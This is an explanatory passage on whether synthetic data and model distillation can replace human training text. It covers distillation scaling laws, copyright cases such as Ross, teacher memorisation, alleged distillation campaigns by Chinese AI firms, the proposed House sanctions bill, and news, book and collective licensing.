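Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this is worth doing. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using pure distillation at a temperature of 1. They found that they could predict a student's error *S* on ordinary text from the teacher's error *T*, the student's number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training:

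*S* = *T* + *g* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

where

*g* = *T*^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*T*/(*d*₁*S*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

*S*₀ is the error the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured errors.

The student's error is the teacher's error (*T*) plus a penalty for imperfect imitation (*g*). A larger student or more text reduces the penalty. A better teacher reduces *T* but increases *g*, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past a certain point, *g* rises faster than *T* falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

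Whether distillation saves computing power depends on whether the developer has to pay for the teacher. The total cost is roughly

3*F*(*N*)*D* + *F*(*M*)(*aD* + 3*bE*)

*F* is the compute needed to run a model of a given size on one token, *M* is the teacher's number of parameters, and *E* is the number of tokens used to train the teacher. *a* is 1 if the developer has to count the compute for running the teacher, and *b* is 1 if it has to count the compute for training the teacher. Each is 0 otherwise.

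Running a teacher model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.7 times as much compute as training a student model with 1 billion parameters on the same text. Training the teacher on 160 billion tokens takes 12.8 times as much as training the student. Together, training both models and running the teacher takes about 16.5 times the compute of training the student alone.

Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher model just to produce a single student gives a worse result than ordinary training with the same computing power. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient up to an amount of text or computing power that increases with the student's size. With enough of both, ordinary training always performs as well.

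A copyright limit would make distillation more attractive, because a developer that is short of text is more likely to be below that threshold. Frontier developers already have teacher models, which they trained to sell as products. But the students in these experiments still trained on human web pages, and the teacher only added information about each page. To do without the pages, a developer needs the teacher to generate new text, and then the quality of that text matters too.

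A less capable teacher can be a better source of training text. The Qwen 2.5 model that Alemohammad and colleagues trained on its own text learned more from the text of a larger model in the same series than from that of a more capable Qwen 3 model, and text from a Llama model often made it worse. If this holds for larger models, a developer might do well to train on text from its own earlier models even when it could use a rival's more capable one. The student was tiny, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a company should train a commercial model.

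### Reasoning, style, facts and news

Reasoning is the easiest thing to learn from synthetic data, and human text may not be the best source for it, because people usually publish their conclusions without every step that led to them. When Pleias removed the written-out reasoning from SYNTH but kept the questions and answers, its model lost about 10 points on questions about nuclear science and 9 on a test of truthfulness, but its recall of facts barely changed. Developers still need human problems and reference works, but they could probably lose a large share of their web text without making their models much worse at mathematics or programming. Human reasoning in law or history is harder to replace because a program can't check the conclusions.

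A developer can also replace most of the human text it uses to teach style. DatologyAI found that only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although chat is one of the main uses of language models. Rephrasing other pages as conversations improved its models, though the benefit levelled off quickly as the conversational share rose. This may not hold for good fiction. The experiments mostly score short answers, so they can't show whether a model that had never read any recent novels would write worse ones. Epoch AI expects that examples of good style and tone may become more valuable to developers, but calls this fairly speculative.

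Facts are much harder to replace, because generating more exercises about one subject doesn't teach a model about another. Pleias tested its largest model on 600 Wikipedia subjects that were absent from its seed articles. The model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects in the seed articles. When it did answer, 62% of the statements that could be checked against Wikipedia were accurate, compared with 82% for subjects in the seed articles. A comparable model trained on the web declined to answer for only 7% of the same 600 subjects and was 81% accurate.

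A developer needs only one good source for each fact. To teach a small model about telecommunications, Pleias generated 460 million tokens from about 93 million tokens of technical standards and Wikipedia articles. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 42% to 57%. A developer that lost access to a textbook could likewise generate training text from another document that contained the same information. It would have a problem only where every source was off limits, which is more likely for local news or specialist research than for widely published facts.

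News has to come from outside the model, but developers may need only a small amount of it. A developer could take a few thousand new articles and generate as many training exercises from them as it liked. It could also have the model search for news when a customer asks about it. Epoch AI points out that if models get better at searching, developers have less reason to collect the same information for training. Developers may still need permission to use what the search finds.

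### From small models to the frontier

Even the larger experiments are tiny compared with frontier training. Meta used over 4,000 times as much computation to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 as DatologyAI used for its 8-billion-parameter model, by a standard estimate (six times parameters times tokens). The experiments' benchmarks are also much easier than the work customers now give frontier models.

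The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic data works as well for larger models. DatologyAI's lead over RedPajama was about seven points at all three model sizes it tested. Yu and Xiong's gains shrank as their models grew, and Kang and colleagues found that a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more.

Large models may also need human text because choosing better web pages makes training more efficient. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, compared open datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the gain from data came from choosing better web pages, but the experiment didn't test synthetic data.

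They warn that their result may not apply to frontier models. A small model can hold only so much, so its developer has to choose its training data carefully. A large model can hold more and may learn something even from mediocre pages, in which case its developer does better with a huge collection than with a small, selective one. If they are right, experiments on small models make human text look more replaceable than it is. Losing billions of ordinary web pages might hardly affect a model with 1 billion parameters, while a frontier model would lose many obscure facts that the smaller model could not have learned anyway.

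## Whether synthetic data and distillation avoid the legal problem

Synthetic text can remove part of a developer's legal risk, because copyright protects an author's expression and a model can write text that contains none of it. But the developer still has to copy a source to rephrase it, and a model trained on another model's output can infringe if it reproduces protected passages, even if it never trained on the original. Distilling a competitor's model also creates a contract risk, because the competitor's terms usually forbid it.

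### One novel in four steps

Suppose a developer copies a novel, trains a teacher model on it, has the teacher write new text, and trains a student model on that text. US copyright law has no general rule that anything made with the help of an infringing copy also infringes, so the novelist has to identify unlawful copying at each step she challenges.

| Step | What could infringe | What synthetic data changes |
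|---|---|---|
| Copying the novel | The download or scan | Nothing |
| Training the teacher | Copies made during training, and any passages the teacher memorises | Nothing |
| Generating text | Text that reproduces or closely adapts the novel | The developer can filter it before using it |
| Training the student | Copies of any infringing text, and any passages the student memorises | The developer no longer needs the novel itself |

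Copying from a copy still counts as copying, so if a student model reproduces a chapter of a novel, its developer can be liable even if the developer never saw the book. Ignorance is not a defence, though it can reduce damages. If none of the novel's expression reaches the student model, the novelist probably has no claim over it, even if the model indirectly learned a lot from her book.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to welcome synthetic data and distillation. Lee sees a possible way for developers to avoid infringement, while Mukherjee and Chang see a way to hide it. They are partly describing different cases. A student model that has learned only general facts and grammar doesn't infringe under current law. A student that can still reproduce a novel from its teacher's training data does infringe, but its developer may escape liability because the novelist can't prove where the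 words came from.

If the novelist sues, she can get some help with proof, because a US court can make a developer hand over its training records. She can also claim profits attributable to the original infringement, and could argue that these include profits from sales of the student model. But she would have to link those sales to her book, and one novel among millions probably accounts for almost none of them. The presumption Mukherjee and Chang propose would therefore change the law considerably.

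### The memos in *Ross*

The closest decided case is *Ross*, because Ross trained its search tool on text that contractors had written from Westlaw's headnotes, not on the headnotes themselves. According to Montgomery-Reeves, a company called LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and they labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant as an answer. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question.

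For example, a headnote might read, "A landlord who knows that a stair is broken must warn a tenant's guests." A drafter could turn it into the question "Must a landlord who knows that a stair is broken warn a tenant's guests?" The question is a new sentence with a new purpose, but it uses almost all of the editor's words.

One of Ross's own experts identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the court decision. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of these headnotes.

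The judge compared the headnotes with the training text, not with anything Ross showed its customers. A developer therefore can't assume that close rewording is safe just because the public will never read it. Using contractors to do the rewording didn't protect Ross either, and on appeal it did not dispute that it was responsible for their work. A developer that runs its own rephrasing model would have even less basis for denying responsibility.

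Machine rephrasing can still be easier to defend than the memos in the Ross case. Westlaw's editors try to keep headnotes within 800 characters, which leaves little room for rewording, while a whole web page leaves much more. The developer can also instruct its model to keep the facts and discard the wording, order and examples. Ross was also building a direct competitor to Westlaw, which weighed heavily against fair use. A developer rephrasing hobbyists' posts about bicycle repair is in a better position, even if some of the rewording is close to the original.

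### How different the new text has to be

A rewrite of a page about rust on a bridge takes mostly facts, which copyright doesn't protect. But changing the words doesn't always avoid infringement. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York found that most of the disputed English abstracts of a Japanese business newspaper's articles infringed, because they followed the articles so closely that they were almost translations.

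Rephrasing a page faithfully can conflict with avoiding copyright claims. Yu and Xiong's method rewards a model for staying close to the original page, so it also keeps the author's organisation of the material, which copyright can protect. A developer worried about lawsuits would want the model to combine facts from several pages and present them in a new order, but that would make it harder to check that nothing was missing.

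Fiction is riskier because the author invented the "facts". In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the same appeals court ruled against a quiz book whose 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* tested knowledge of things the writers had made up. Questions and answers are one of the most common forms of synthetic data. A model that turns a novel into a thousand questions about its characters does much the same thing as the quiz book, although its developer can argue that training a model is more transformative than entertaining fans.

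Judge Stein faced a similar issue in the OpenAI litigation in October 2025, when he refused to dismiss a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels. He held that a jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the books, but did not decide whether the summaries were fair use.

Even if the generated text is different enough from the source, the developer has still copied the source to produce it. US courts sometimes excuse such intermediate copying. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the federal appeals court in California let Accolade copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, because it had no other way to reach the unprotected functional parts of the code. The trial judge in *Ross* rejected the comparison, partly because Ross could get at the law without copying Westlaw's wording.

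Developers who rephrase factual pages can make a reasonable argument from *Sega*, because they copy the page to extract information that nobody owns. The argument is weaker for novels, where most of what the rephrasing model extracts belongs to the author.

### Text the teacher has memorised

A developer that generates text without giving the teacher model any source text avoids making a new copy. However, the teacher model may reproduce training data it has memorised.

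Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much open-weight models had memorised in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

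For *P* to reach 50%, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a similar-sized Llama model from 2023. It had memorised hardly any of most other books, and only 0.13% of a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

A memorised passage reaches the student only if it appears in the generated training text, and a teacher solving algebra problems is unlikely to reproduce Harry Potter. Rare leaks could still add up at the scale of pretraining. If a developer generated 10 trillion tokens as 10 billion documents, and one document in a million contained a memorised passage, there would be 10,000 such documents. If those passages were spread across thousands of books, they would probably have little effect, because models mostly memorise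 text that is repeated in their training data. The risk is greater for a few famous books that the teacher reproduces often.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training data distilled models memorise, using three families of open models. The distilled "student" models memorised less than half as much of the data as models fine-tuned on it directly. But training on the teacher's written text, rather than its probabilities, led students to pick up 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. A developer using a rival's commercial service normally sees only the written text, so it would have to use the riskier method.

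These results are consistent with Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that a model's verbatim recall dropped when it trained on its own unprompted text. Distillation greatly reduces memorisation but may not eliminate it.

Developers can also search the generated text and delete any passages that match protected books. This requires the books or an index of their word sequences, so a developer that has deleted every copy of a novel will find it harder to prove that its synthetic data contains none of it. A filter that matches word sequences would also miss a close retelling of the plot.

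### Who controls a model's answers

A company whose model serves as a teacher has a weaker copyright claim than a novelist whose book is used for training. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that US copyright requires a human author. A model's unedited answers therefore generally have no copyright owner, unless they reproduce somebody else's work.

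Frontier developers rely on their terms of service instead. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) doubts that these terms have much legal force. When Henderson and Lemley wrote it, no developer had sued to enforce them, although some had suspended accounts. The article considers bans on building competing models even less likely to be enforceable than bans on harmful uses.

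Federal copyright law overrides some contracts that try to control copying. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. A defendant in a lawsuit over distillation would cite that ruling. The developer suing would cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory, even though copyright didn't protect the listings.

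A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer posts a million of a model's answers online, a company that downloads them has made no promise to the model's developer. The developer might accuse the company of encouraging the customer to break the agreement, but it would need to show that the company did more than download the answers. Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with its contracts as well as for infringement.

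The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers US computer fraud and trade secret law probably inadequate against large, state-affiliated distillation campaigns. According to an article on a Chinese business website, 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), these laws are inadequate because prosecutors have trouble reaching people overseas and a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to connect particular outputs with a rival model's abilities.

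Without a good legal remedy, developers mostly have to protect their outputs by detecting suspicious customers and cutting them off.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its figures for each company are very uneven:

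| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

The exchanges contain little text by the standards of pretraining. If each produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 33 billion, which is a tenth of what the K2 Team used for supervised fine-tuning of its largest model and about 0.2% of what it used for pretraining. The exchanges could still be valuable, because they concentrated on skills that are expensive to teach. Anthropic also found companies using Claude to grade answers or produce tasks for reinforcement learning, but none of these uses would replace a lost archive of books or newspapers.

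Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it without permission. It attributed the distillation campaigns to the companies it accused by matching technical records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so outsiders have reason to want evidence from someone else.

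The US government later made broader accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about distillation. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

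The agencies claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. This is a much stronger claim than that the companies broke the rules. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the first US government responses in April, supports sanctions but acknowledges that the public record then did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

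The advisory also lists many models and skills, but some of its dates are puzzling. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released both models, so only later updates to them could have been trained on GPT-5's output.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News'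 *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The comparison with American companies is fair as far as open models go, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia mocked the White House's claim, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia gave Fable's release date as 1 July and Kimi K3's as 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. This is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but a weaker one to the claim that it used Fable in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

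American developers defend training on other people's text without permission as fair use, while asking the government to stop others from training on their models' output. These positions can be consistent, because a developer's customers agree to a contract, unlike most readers of a novel. But a website whose terms forbid scraping could make the same contract argument against the developers.

### The House bill

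Congress has considered sanctions to make up for the weakness of these contracts. The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. A week later the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

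As introduced, the bill targets the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. It covers anyone who gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, or from how those queries fit another model's development schedule. The bill doesn't cover training that the model's owner allows.

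The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible. The State Department would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. An export control committee would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The President could also choose to freeze their US assets.

Critics object to basing sanctions on terms of service because these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The report describes one proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and another to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. These changes would exclude a researcher who accidentally breaks one clause but still cover what Anthropic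 alleges.

The bill would do little about distillation between American companies. It punishes only foreign people and companies, protects only closed models with American owners, and gives those owners no new right to sue. If a copyright ruling pushed one American developer to train on another's outputs, the developer whose outputs were used would still have to rely on its contract and security.

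The government may not need the bill to act. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends considering two existing tools, the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. A separate bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models.

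### Open-weight models as lawful teachers

A developer can avoid most of these problems by distilling another company's model whose licence allows it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't forbid training on their outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. The developer can run these models on its own computers, so it also gets the full set of next-token probabilities, which closed services usually withhold.

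This distinction is easy to blur. The agencies' advisory, for example, lists GPT-OSS-20B among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had given everyone permission to use it.

Some open-weight licences do have conditions. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence lets developers train other models on its outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model has to start its name with "Llama". This is more of a deterrent for a company with its own brand than for a hobbyist. A developer mixing data from dozens of models has to track the licence conditions on every batch, as EngGPT2's developers found with NVIDIA's dataset.

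A permissive licence covers only the rights of the company that grants it. Alibaba can let a developer use Qwen's outputs, but it can't give permission on behalf of a novelist whose book Qwen memorised. The Apache and MIT licences disclaim any warranty that the material doesn't infringe other people's rights. If the student model reproduces the novel, its developer can't make Alibaba pay any damages.

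The teacher model may also have learned from a closed model without permission. The K2 Team, for example, used Kimi K3 as a teacher. If the White House is right about Moonshot, some of Claude's abilities may have reached K2-Horizon through K3. The K2 Team would not have broken Anthropic's terms by using K3's outputs, and the House bill as introduced targets extraction from closed models. But Just Security warns that sanctions freezing the assets of Chinese developers would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on those developers' open models.

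### Which routes each outcome leaves open

The four legal outcomes affect these methods differently. The last column shows what happens if a court also extends remedies to existing models.

| Source of training text | Lawful-copy rule | Competing-use rule | General licence rule | Existing-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing protected text | Allowed from lawful copies | Often needs a licence | Needs a licence or payment | Also needs a model that remains lawful |
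| New text from the developer's existing teacher | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Blocked if the order covers the teacher |
| Checked solutions to new problems | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Also needs a model that remains lawful |
| Outputs of an open-weight model | Allowed if its licence permits | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Uncertain |
| Outputs of a rival's closed model, against its terms | Contract risk | Contract risk | Contract risk | Contract risk, and the rival may have to withdraw the model |

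Under the lawful-copy rule, a developer that downloads pirated books has still acquired them unlawfully, even if it rephrases them before training. If it buys the books instead, the only legal benefit of rephrasing them is a lower risk that the model will reproduce passages.

Courts applying the competing-use rule would probably treat rephrasing much as the Third Circuit treated Ross's memos. A developer that rewrites a newspaper's archive to build a news chatbot has copied the archive for a competing product, even if the training data is worded differently. It would be safer to gather the facts from sources that don't require a licence and have a model write them up. An existing teacher model that can supply the facts could also help, provided its outputs don't closely follow the newspaper's articles.

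The general licence rule creates the strongest legal incentive to generate text with an old teacher model, because it covers only protected works used in future training. Whether this avoids the need for a licence depends on how lawmakers define "use". They could require payment for any model derived, even indirectly, from protected text, under a presumption like Mukherjee and Chang's. A charge on the revenue of every commercial model, whatever its training data, would remove the incentive.

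A court that ordered a developer to stop using its old model would also have to decide what to do about text the model had already written. The developer could have years of synthetic data in storage, most of it unlike any particular book. An order to delete all of it would be hard to justify if the aim was only to remove infringing copies, and easier if the aim was to take away what the developer had gained from infringement.

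Open-weight teacher models might remain available after a court order against the company that made them, since thousands of other people already have copies. But whether those people face the same legal problem depends on the reason for the order. If the court acted because the company had downloaded pirated books, the model's other users would have done nothing similar. If the court found that the model contained copies of the books, as the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, everyone who downloaded the model would have copied the books too.

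## Licensed, purchased and openly licensed data as the alternative

Developers that lose free use of protected text can generate a replacement, but they can also buy copies, pay for licences, or train on text that anyone may use. So far, those under legal pressure have mostly sought other human work. Their choices are the best evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter rule, although no American court has yet banned a frontier developer from training on protected text.

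### Buying and scanning books

According to Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz*, Anthropic started with pirated books but grew "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons", though it had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world".

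Anthropic called the programme Project Panama. Court filings quoted by Price (2026) show that Anthropic bought millions of books, often tens of thousands at a time, from sellers including the used-book dealers Better World Books and World of Books. A contractor cut off the spines, scanned the loose pages and sent the paper for recycling. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a firm that could convert 500,000 to two million books in six months. Executives hoped Claude would learn to write better from books than from the web. They also saw books as protection against model collapse, because most contain no model-written text.

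Destroying the books may have been legally safer than keeping them. Alsup approved the scanning partly because each digital copy replaced a printed one. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) points out that a developer that kept both would need a different and less certain argument.

Other companies seem to be doing the same. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes how a reporter hid a tracking device in a rare book in August 2026 and followed it to a building in Las Vegas where Amazon scans and destroys books. Amazon told GeekWire that it buys books to improve its products, but wouldn't confirm that it trains AI on them. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 2077AI, which presents itself as a non-profit that builds open datasets, asked an antiquarian bookseller in the Netherlands to ship 3,001 titles,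 mostly recent academic books, to China. 2077AI didn't answer questions about what the books were for.

Anthropic therefore responded to legal risk by changing how it obtained human text. A spokesperson told Sataua that Claude's training mix includes internally generated data as well as public web pages and commercially acquired datasets. But nothing in these documents suggests that concerns about piracy led Anthropic to generate more data.

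Developers would likely respond this way under the lawful-copy rule. Project Panama provides little evidence of how they would respond to the competing-use and general licence rules, since buying a book wouldn't satisfy either.

### Record companies and picture libraries

Music companies have got further than book publishers by persuading developers to replace existing models. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled their lawsuits against Udio, whose model generates songs, and Warner settled with Udio's competitor Suno. The Copyright Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West* reports that Universal and Udio planned a subscription service for 2026, with a model retrained only on licensed music from artists who opt in, and that Suno agreed to phase out its current models in favour of licensed ones.

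The record companies also got some control over the products. Udio stopped users from sharing songs outside its service, and Suno agreed to stop free-tier users from downloading what they made with its new models. A developer comparing a licence with synthetic data has to consider restrictions like these as well as the licence fee.

Neither announcement proposed replacing the record companies' music with generated songs. But music is much easier to license than text, because three companies control most popular recordings and no three companies control most of the web. A start-up called Klay signed deals with all three record companies before launching its product.

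Adobe tried to avoid the problem from the start by training its Firefly image generator on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright had expired. It advertised Firefly as safe for businesses. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them by Adobe's competitor Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these images to the stock library, which accepted AI-generated pictures.

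Adobe had trained partly on images from a rival, Midjourney, while paying for licensed data. The uploaders could license whatever rights they had in the images, but they couldn't promise that Midjourney had trained on licensed pictures. Text marketplaces will have the same problem as more authors write with chatbots.

### What developers get from news licences

OpenAI signed its first big news deal with the Associated Press in July 2023 and followed it with agreements with Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and others. *AI's New Data Economy Has a Landlord Problem*, an article by someone who manages data for an AI company, puts News Corp's deal at $250 million and Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI at $130 million a year. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* lists two confidential deals with the academic publisher Wiley for $23 million and $21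 million.

It is less clear how much of this money pays for training. Sag describes the Axel Springer and News Corp deals as payment for access to paywalled articles and permission to summarise them in ChatGPT's answers. Paid access is more reliable than scraping, which can fail whenever a website changes its layout, and it avoids claims that the developer broke the site's terms. Meta's 2025 deals with CNN, Fox News and others let its chatbot answer questions with links to their articles. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) says that many AI licences do cover training, and that they routinely include rules on displaying summaries, deleting data, reporting usage and crediting sources. It adds that the terms are often strictly confidential, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

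The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* bases its case for a working market mainly on more than 30 direct deals for text and an estimate that the market is worth $2.5 billion and could reach $30 billion within a decade. The deals are real, but the estimate is weaker evidence about text because Reuters reported the same two figures in April 2024 for AI training data in general.

Stratton attributes nearly 4,000 licences to the news company Dow Jones, the largest figure in this debate. The Copyright Alliance lists these as permissions for Factiva Smart Summary, a Dow Jones product that summarises news for business customers. They show that one company can sign up thousands of publishers, but they don't permit anyone to train a frontier model.

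Legal uncertainty could explain why so few clear training licences exist. Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained without unlicensed work. He told a UK Parliament committee that AI companies had made at least 30 massive deals before 2025, and that the main obstacle to more was the companies' own unwillingness to license. Reema Selhi, who represents visual artists, told the committee that many owners got nothing because AI companies didn't think they needed permission. If Newton-Rex and Selhi are right, Stratton has good reason to expect many more deals once developers lose in court.

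### How pooled licences work

A developer can't negotiate separately with every author, so several organisations offer collective licensing. In traditional collective licensing, owners authorise a collecting society to license their works. The society sells one licence covering all of them, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the owners.

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American society that began by licensing photocopying, has added AI rights to the licences it sells companies for internal use. In 2025 it announced a separate licence for training AI systems. CCC describes its licences as voluntary, opt-in and non-exclusive. A copyright owner who joins can still make a separate deal with OpenAI, and a developer gets no rights to the works of owners who haven't joined. Sag doubts that CCC has permission from all the owners it would need.

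The Nordic countries deal with missing owners through extended collective licensing. A society that represents enough owners of a certain type of work can also license the works of non-members, unless those owners object. A developer could use this to license nearly every novel in a language from one society, if lawmakers extended it to AI training.

Dividing the money is harder because, as Sag points out, nobody can tell which texts shaped a model's answers. But the society could pay by length. Suppose (with invented figures) that it licenses two million books of 100,000 tokens each for $100 million. Each book earns $50, which is worth sending to the publisher. At the same rate, a blog post of 1,000 tokens earns 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's $1 minimum. Payment by length can work for books, though Sag is right that it fails for most of the web.

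Newer schemes are designed to automate licensing. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed the Really Simple Licensing standard when it launched in September 2025. A website links to machine-readable licence terms from its robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may copy. The site can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each page copied or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. A non-profit called the RSL Collective negotiates for sites that don't want to do so themselves. No major AI company had agreed to pay under the standard at launch.

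In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began testing a system that can enforce such a price. It blocks an AI company's crawler until the company agrees to pay the site's fee for each page.

Automatic payment weakens part of Sag's argument because it can reduce the cost of a transaction almost to zero. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would fill 15 billion pages at 1,000 tokens a page. A fee of a tenth of a cent per page would come to $15 million, which any frontier developer could afford.

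But a blogger with 200 posts would earn only 20 cents each time a developer copied the whole site, and might reasonably not bother to join. The fee also goes to the website's operator, who may not own the content. Reddit, for example, doesn't own its users' posts. Cloudflare's system therefore helps developers get access to pages more than it helps them get permission to use what's on them.

Other marketplaces pay publishers when a model uses their work to answer a question, rather than when it trains on that work. ProRata.ai, for example, runs a search service that shares revenue with more than 500 publications. It estimates how much each source contributed to an answer, which is much easier when the software has just looked up five articles than when a model has learned from billions of pages. Woahn expects publishers to earn the most from this use of their work in answers.

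### What share of the data licences could cover

Sag says that the licensing deals in the headlines cover a "tiny fraction" of the data that frontier models need, and the figures for news support him. Stratton's fifteen news groups supply about 10% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, which contains only about nine billion tokens. A tenth of that would be 900 million tokens, or about one in every 17,000 of the tokens used to train Llama 3.

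The 4,000 publishers in the Dow Jones scheme also have large archives. If each published as much as the New York Times, a year of their articles would come to 190 billion tokens, or 1.3% of Llama 3's training data. Twenty years would come to about a quarter, but hardly any of them publish that much.

Books could supply more. Ten million books, at 100,000 tokens each, would provide a trillion tokens, or about 7% of Llama 3's training data. That share is still small, but Anthropic went to great trouble to get books because it thought they were more useful per token than web pages.

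The relevant share also depends on which rule the law adopts. The Copyright Alliance's evidence comes from the kind of owner that the competing-use rule would favour. Sag's objection is much stronger under a general licence rule based on consent, because that rule would also cover millions of people who have never heard of a collecting society.

### Training on openly licensed text

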